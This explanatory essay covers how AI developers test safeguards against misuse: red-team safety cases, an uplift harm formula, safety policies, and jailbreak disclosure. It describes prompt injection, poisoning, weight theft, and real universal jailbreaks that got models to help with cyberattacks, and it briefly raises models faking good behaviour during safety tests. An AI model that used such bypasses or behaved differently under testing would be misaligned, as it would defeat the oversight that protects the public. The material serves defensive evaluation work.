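RAND has moved towards separate ratings within its own framework. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) define a second set of five levels for the techniques behind a model, because an employee can give away an idea in conversation but can't recite the weights. They suggest that a company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its ideas. An average rating of level 3 would understate the protection of the weights and overstate that of the ideas.

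A profile gives each cell of the threat model its own entry, in whatever unit suits it. Here are four entries that the bookshop's owner might write:

| Attack | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A customer emails to ask for a forbidden refund | Refunds obtained, by number of tries | 6% on one try, 70% within 100 |
| An outsider plants instructions on a tracking page | Harmful actions, whether concealed or not | 2 in 400 pages, with filters on |
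| A customer poisons the emails used for training | Number of poisoned emails needed | Not tested |
| A criminal group steals the supplier's weights | RAND level | Supplier reports SL3, nobody has checked |

The third row is the best argument for reporting a profile rather than a score. A profile shows an untested attack as a gap, whereas a score either omits the attack with no sign that it is missing or includes an assumed result for it.

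Few buyers will read a 24-cell profile for each of five products, and a seller can advertise only the two best cells. Ordering the rows by severity would help. Moia and colleagues already rate threats this way and match them to different uses of a model.

Attackers can also combine attacks from different cells. RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes prompts that make a system run unauthorised code, and Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents issued commands that would have let an attacker run any program on the user's machine. An injection or a poisoned document could therefore be the first step in a theft, even if a profile lists these attacks in separate rows. The owner can add rows for the most plausible combinations, though nobody can list them all.

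A single score also misses the combination unless its designers thought of it. A buyer who still wants a single score can calculate one from a profile, weighting its parts to suit their business, but nobody can work out the profile from the score.

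## From test results to a decision about release

The bookshop's owner now has a profile of test results, but must still decide whether to let the agent keep answering customers. Developers of leading AI models make the same kind of decision before each release, with much more at stake. They would have released nothing if they had waited for a model that nobody could break. In December 2025, Davies reported that testers at UK AISI had found jailbreaks for every system they had tried. A developer therefore has to argue that the harm attackers could still do is acceptable.

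### The five UK AISI steps

UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, recommends that developers build this argument in five steps:

1. **State the requirement.** The rule "users may not carry out cyberattacks with the model" becomes "safeguards must prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks with the model". The developer also names the attackers and any assumptions.
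2. **Plan the safeguards.** System safeguards stop people who have access from getting harmful behavior. Access safeguards keep attackers out altogether, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two kinds working over time.
3. **Gather evidence.** This can come from red teams, fixed sets of requests and automated attacks. Outsiders should produce some of it or check it.
4. **Plan regular reassessment.** New jailbreaks can undo safeguards that were good enough at launch.
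5. **Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.** The developer writes a justification, shows it to outsiders for criticism and ideally publishes a redacted version.

The steps suit many kinds of misuse but don't cover theft of the weights. They also don't specify how much evidence is enough. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* addresses which measures of a safeguard to use and what threshold to set for a given level of risk. The institute answers with a worked example that its staff wrote with outside researchers.

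### A safety case for an imaginary developer

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary developer whose assistant could help people cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The developer claims that, with safeguards, the assistant adds less than a threshold T to the harm expected each year.

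The argument starts by defining the attacker as a novice who works alone, has little or no relevant experience and can spend less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice puts more than two weeks into it. The developer must show separately that the assistant couldn't raise the risk above T in some other way, such as by helping experts.

Specialists in the threat then write harmful requests that represent the steps towards the harm. Red-team members try to get these requests answered, in any order and wording. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards. Each member's results are plotted as a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent.

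Account bans need a separate test. If the developer actually banned testers, they would spend time opening new accounts instead of looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer therefore leaves their accounts open, tells them when they would have been banned, and adds time to their score for each ban. A second red team measures how much time to add by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that testers can't use. For example, if a tester fulfils ten requests in 20 hours but would have been banned three times, and a new account takes eight hours to get, the curve shows ten requests in 44 hours.

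Patching is also awkward to test, because the developer updates the live system against newly discovered jailbreaks every 24 hours, and a tester with a universal jailbreak could get through the whole set of requests before the next update. Clymer and colleagues assume that a real novice can use only about three answers a day, so in the test the developer patches after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. If testers rarely find jailbreaks, the developer can make several variations of each one and give them to different testers, which gives a steadier estimate of how well patching works.

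### Turning delay into expected harm

The curves show how much time the safeguards cost an attacker. An "uplift model" converts that time into harm. In simplified notation:

added harm per year = a × D × (p_safe − p_none)

Here, a is the number of attempts per year and D is the damage from each success. The chance that an attempt succeeds is p_safe with the safeguarded assistant and p_none with no assistant.

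Clymer and colleagues assume that safeguards affect attackers only by slowing them down. Suppose r requests take r ÷ Q days with an unprotected assistant, where Q is the number of requests per day, and evading the safeguards takes another E(r) days. Then:

p_safe after (r ÷ Q + E(r)) days = p_unprotected after (r ÷ Q) days

The novice makes the same progress, only later. The following numbers are invented. They describe a developer whose assistant could help novices write a destructive computer virus:

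- Novices make ten attempts a year and give up after 100 days, and each success does $100 million of damage.
- With no assistant, an attempt has a 1% chance of success.
- With an unprotected assistant, the chance grows by 0.1 percentage points a day, to 10% after 100 days.
- A novice makes two requests a day, so each takes half a day of work.
- Evading the safeguards takes two more days per request, including time lost to bans.

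Each request now takes 2.5 days, so the novice gets 40 answers in 100 days. The unprotected assistant would have given that many in 20 days, so the chance of success is 2%.

| Situation | Answers in 100 days | Chance of success | Expected harm per year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | None | 1% | $10 million | None |
| Assistant without safeguards | 200 | 10% | $100 million | $90 million |
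| Assistant with safeguards | 40 | 2% | $20 million | $10 million |
| A jailbreak cuts evasion to half a day per request | 100 | 5% | $50 million | $40 million |

If the threshold T is $15 million, the developer can release the safeguarded assistant but has to act when the jailbreak appears. (The full model lets some novices give up sooner than others.)

The answer depends on guesses as well as measurements. With 20 attempts a year instead of ten, the safeguarded assistant would add $20 million in harm and fail, even if the red team's results were the same. The formula can also mislead when evasion is very slow. If evasion took six days per request, the formula would give a novice about a 0.8% chance of success, which is worse than having no assistant. Novices would presumably stop using the assistant, so a developer should count their added harm as zero rather than as a negative number that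 offsets harm from more persistent attackers.

Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but they think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. They also warn that a developer who makes every guess as pessimistic as possible may end up "crying wolf". Their position seems reasonable as long as the developer shows how much the result changes with each guess. In the example above, a reader would want to know that the release depends on there being fewer than 15 attempts a year.

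### Where the argument could fail

The calculation gives an upper limit on harm only if the tests are harder on the safeguards than real attackers will be. Much of the safety case consists of reasons to believe the tests meet this condition.

The requests have to represent what novices would ask, which is difficult for a category such as cybercrime because it contains many routes to harm. Clymer and colleagues suggest that the developer choose tasks that are unusually easy to get help with or unusually close to harmless work. If testers can't get help with those, attackers probably can't get help with the others. This works only if experts can tell in advance which tasks are easiest to get help with. UK AISI's jailbreak times on a single model ranged from minutes to hours depending on the topic, so a bad choice could make the safeguards look far stronger than they are.

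The testers also have to be better than novices at evading safeguards. The imaginary developer hires people with a record of doing so, pays them for each success, replaces those who do badly, and makes sure none of them owns shares in the company. It also gives them any information about the safeguards that an attacker could get. But far more people can attack a released model, and a novice can use whatever the best of them discovers. Clymer and colleagues answer that testing continues after release. The red team searches the internet for new jailbreaks and buys them on black markets, as a novice could, and the developer buys up any that sell for less than a novice might pay. This does not deal with jailbreaks that a few people share in private.

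A real company may not have such a good red team. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, includes the goal of making the company's own testers better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bounty programmes combined. Clymer and colleagues require only that each tester be better than the average novice, which is much easier. Anthropic's comparison seems more relevant if novices can use jailbreaks that other people have found.

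The safeguards in the test should be no stronger than the live ones. In the example, the only difference is that the test version is patched more often. Clymer and colleagues defend this by saying that a novice wouldn't benefit from more than three answers a day. This is their least convincing reply, because a novice who expects a jailbreak to stop working tomorrow has a good reason to ask a hundred questions tonight and save the answers. The reply is stronger for later stages of a project, because the novice can't ask tonight about problems that haven't come up yet.

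Finally, the developer has to patch the safeguards before harm occurs. It promises to strengthen them or restrict access within a month of a forecast that the risk will cross the threshold. Clymer and colleagues simulated the release of a universal jailbreak by making all the safeguards fail at once. With their example settings, the yearly risk took three months to reach the threshold, because novices still needed a long time to finish their projects. For harms that take only days, they accept that a developer probably couldn't react in time, and they leave the problem open. The simulation also assumes that no more people attempt misuse once a jailbreak is public, which seems optimistic.

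This all assumes that the model behaves the same in tests as it does after release. In May 2025, Clymer and colleagues judged that language models couldn't fake good behavior reliably enough to get through safety testing. A developer would have to make that judgement again for every new model.

### Why a passing result expires

New attacks are the most obvious reason to repeat a test. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) reported in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that the same model had helped with cyberattacks when given a universal jailbreak.

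A developer's response to an attack also makes earlier test results out of date. Before releasing Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, Anthropic and outside teams spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. The model's system card, as quoted by SC Media, described breaking the cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult" though not impossible. Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on the model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials had learned that Amazon researchers could get the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

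Access returned on July 1 with a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The results from before the launch were measured without this filter, so anyone relying on them would need new figures for both security and usefulness.

Anthropic considered the bypass minor because every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code. The government evidently took it more seriously at first. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes officials improvising and passing on their concerns informally. Nobody had agreed beforehand how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify withdrawing a model, so the same finding could support either view.

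Anthropic has since drafted a scale for cyber jailbreaks that runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). It measures how much a jailbreak helps an attacker beyond the tools available at the time. Suppose a jailbreak gets a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious if no other tool could find the flaw, but today it would score CJS-0 because every scanner detects it. Similarly, better public tools raise p_none in the uplift formula, so the harm that the assistant adds falls even if total harm is rising.

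An agent that could only write instructions last month may be able to carry them out once the operator connects it to other software. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) therefore recommends testing the agent together with all its tools, including whether people can interrupt it when something goes wrong. The review also notes that monitoring, filtering and withdrawing access work only while the developer controls the model, so a new test result is of little use once the weights are public.

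### A result for each version of the system

Two customers of the same developer may use the same model with very different safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Anthropic gave Fable strong safeguards for general use and released Mythos, which has fewer, only to selected partners. A single robustness score for the underlying model would be wrong for at least one of the two products.

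In 2026, GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* proposed that developers report whether safeguards are adequate for each major deployment configuration. This is one of seven recommendations from GovAI, a research organisation. The others would have developers:

- use shared benchmarks, with separate results for each kind of biological risk and for harmless requests that the safeguards block
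- report how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs when they do
- state how the requirements become stricter as the model becomes more helpful for biological misuse
- explain how they reassess the safeguards after new findings
- give vetted scientists access to abilities that the public version blocks
- add other oversight wherever they relax the model's restrictions for those scientists

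The last two address the problem that strong filters also block legitimate biology work. They also show why separate results for each configuration matter. A vetted scientist's account may have weak filters and strong identity checks. A jailbreak test would make that account look unsafe, while a test of the public version would miss the risk of someone stealing the scientist's password.

GovAI notes that current evaluations mostly cover safeguards in the model and neglect access controls and monitoring after release. It sketches a way to combine results for all three into "safeguard levels", similar to RAND's security levels for model weights. Each level is meant to show which attackers a deployment can withstand, which is more useful to know than an average score. A developer could define these attackers with tiers like Zhang's. Until there are good tests for monitoring and access controls,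 part of each level would rest on expert judgement.

NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) is working on the related problem of comparing evaluations of biological abilities between organisations and countries. It separates what evaluators tested, such as a bare model, a configured system or a set of safeguards, from what their findings can establish. A developer that tested only the bare model would then have to say so before making claims about the product.

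### What company policies and laws require

Nearly every leading developer has published a policy on severe risks, and most call for effective safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of these policies, as of December 2025, with the EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 law. The table adds Anthropic's current policy, which replaces the version METR compared.

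| Policy or law | What it requires of safeguards | Numerical limit |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | The system answers few restricted biology and chemistry questions | Under 1 in 20 |
| OpenAI | Each safeguard meets an "efficacy threshold" | None given |
| Google DeepMind | A company body finds the safety case adequate | None given |
| G42 | Four levels, of which the highest resists attackers with state support | None given |
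| Anthropic | Filters are at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers | None given |
| EU Code of Practice | Safeguards are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" | None given |
| California's SB 53 | The developer publishes its thresholds and reviews its safeguards before release | None given |

xAI's limit is the only number here, and it measures refusals on an internal set of questions. The policy text that METR quotes doesn't mention jailbreaks. As the results for Kimi K3.1 Pro show, a model can refuse nearly all direct requests and still be very easy to break.

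Anthropic's standard is relative, so the company could compare old and new filters fairly precisely by testing both with the same attacks. But attackers improve, so filters as good as the first ones may protect less each year. The company also recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation itself but doesn't guarantee it. In a 2025 report on an earlier version of the policy, Anthropic acknowledged that its robustness standard could reasonably be interpreted in several ways.

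GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally made a stronger commitment, which was to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. The February 2026 version separated what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that a careful developer who pauses while others carry on may leave the world less safe. It also said that it would probably find strong protection against misuse by states difficult or impossible to achieve alone. The argument is plausible, but it makes the standard for release depend partly on competitors, and outsiders can't easily check that.

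The EU's Code of Practice gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers and may go ahead only if they find the risks acceptable. The Code mentions jailbreaking and malicious fine-tuning as examples of adversarial pressure, and takes into account how the developer releases the model. Developers must work out for themselves what "sufficiently robust" means.

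*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve company policies on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The scores cover only what the companies wrote down, so a company with good private practices could still score badly. The omissions matter in California because the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own policy. Since a vague promise is harder to break than a precise one, the law may encourage developers to write vague policies.

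A law that set one attack success rate for every developer would also have to fix the requests, the number of tries and the judge, and developers could then train for that test. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard specifies its tests in this way, but only as a lower limit. A more workable rule might require each developer to publish its own threshold and test procedure before testing starts. Stelling and colleagues argue that an explicit risk tolerance gives outsiders something fixed to compare against, so they can notice when a company weakens its standards.

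### Jailbreaks that nobody reports

A developer that promises to patch within a month needs to hear about jailbreaks, and so does anyone checking the promise. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report them. Both companies run bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to weapons, in which participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and can't see how the company grades their work. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI evidence of a universal jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

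Developers' control over how flaws are reported and graded weakens the evidence for release. A developer that ignores reports of flaws will underestimate its own risk. It may prefer not to know about a flaw, since a written record could help someone who later sues. Outsiders can't tell whether a model has few public jailbreaks because it is robust or because the people who broke it agreed not to publish. Developers also grade the severity of each finding themselves, and a low grade makes their safeguards look better.

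Some secrecy is justified, because publishing a working jailbreak before the fix gives it to attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and propose the compromise that conventional security reached decades ago, in which researchers would keep a finding private for a limited period. They could still warn governments and other affected developers during that period, and could then describe the finding in general terms. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 already works much like this. Anyone can submit a finding without signing an agreement, though the company doesn't pay for it.

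In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them by a common standard and publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how serious they were and how long the fixes took. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he has an interest in more outside testing. But the figures would fill an important gap in a safety case like the one by Clymer and colleagues. There, the developer promises fixes within one month, and at present usually only the developer knows whether it meets that deadline.
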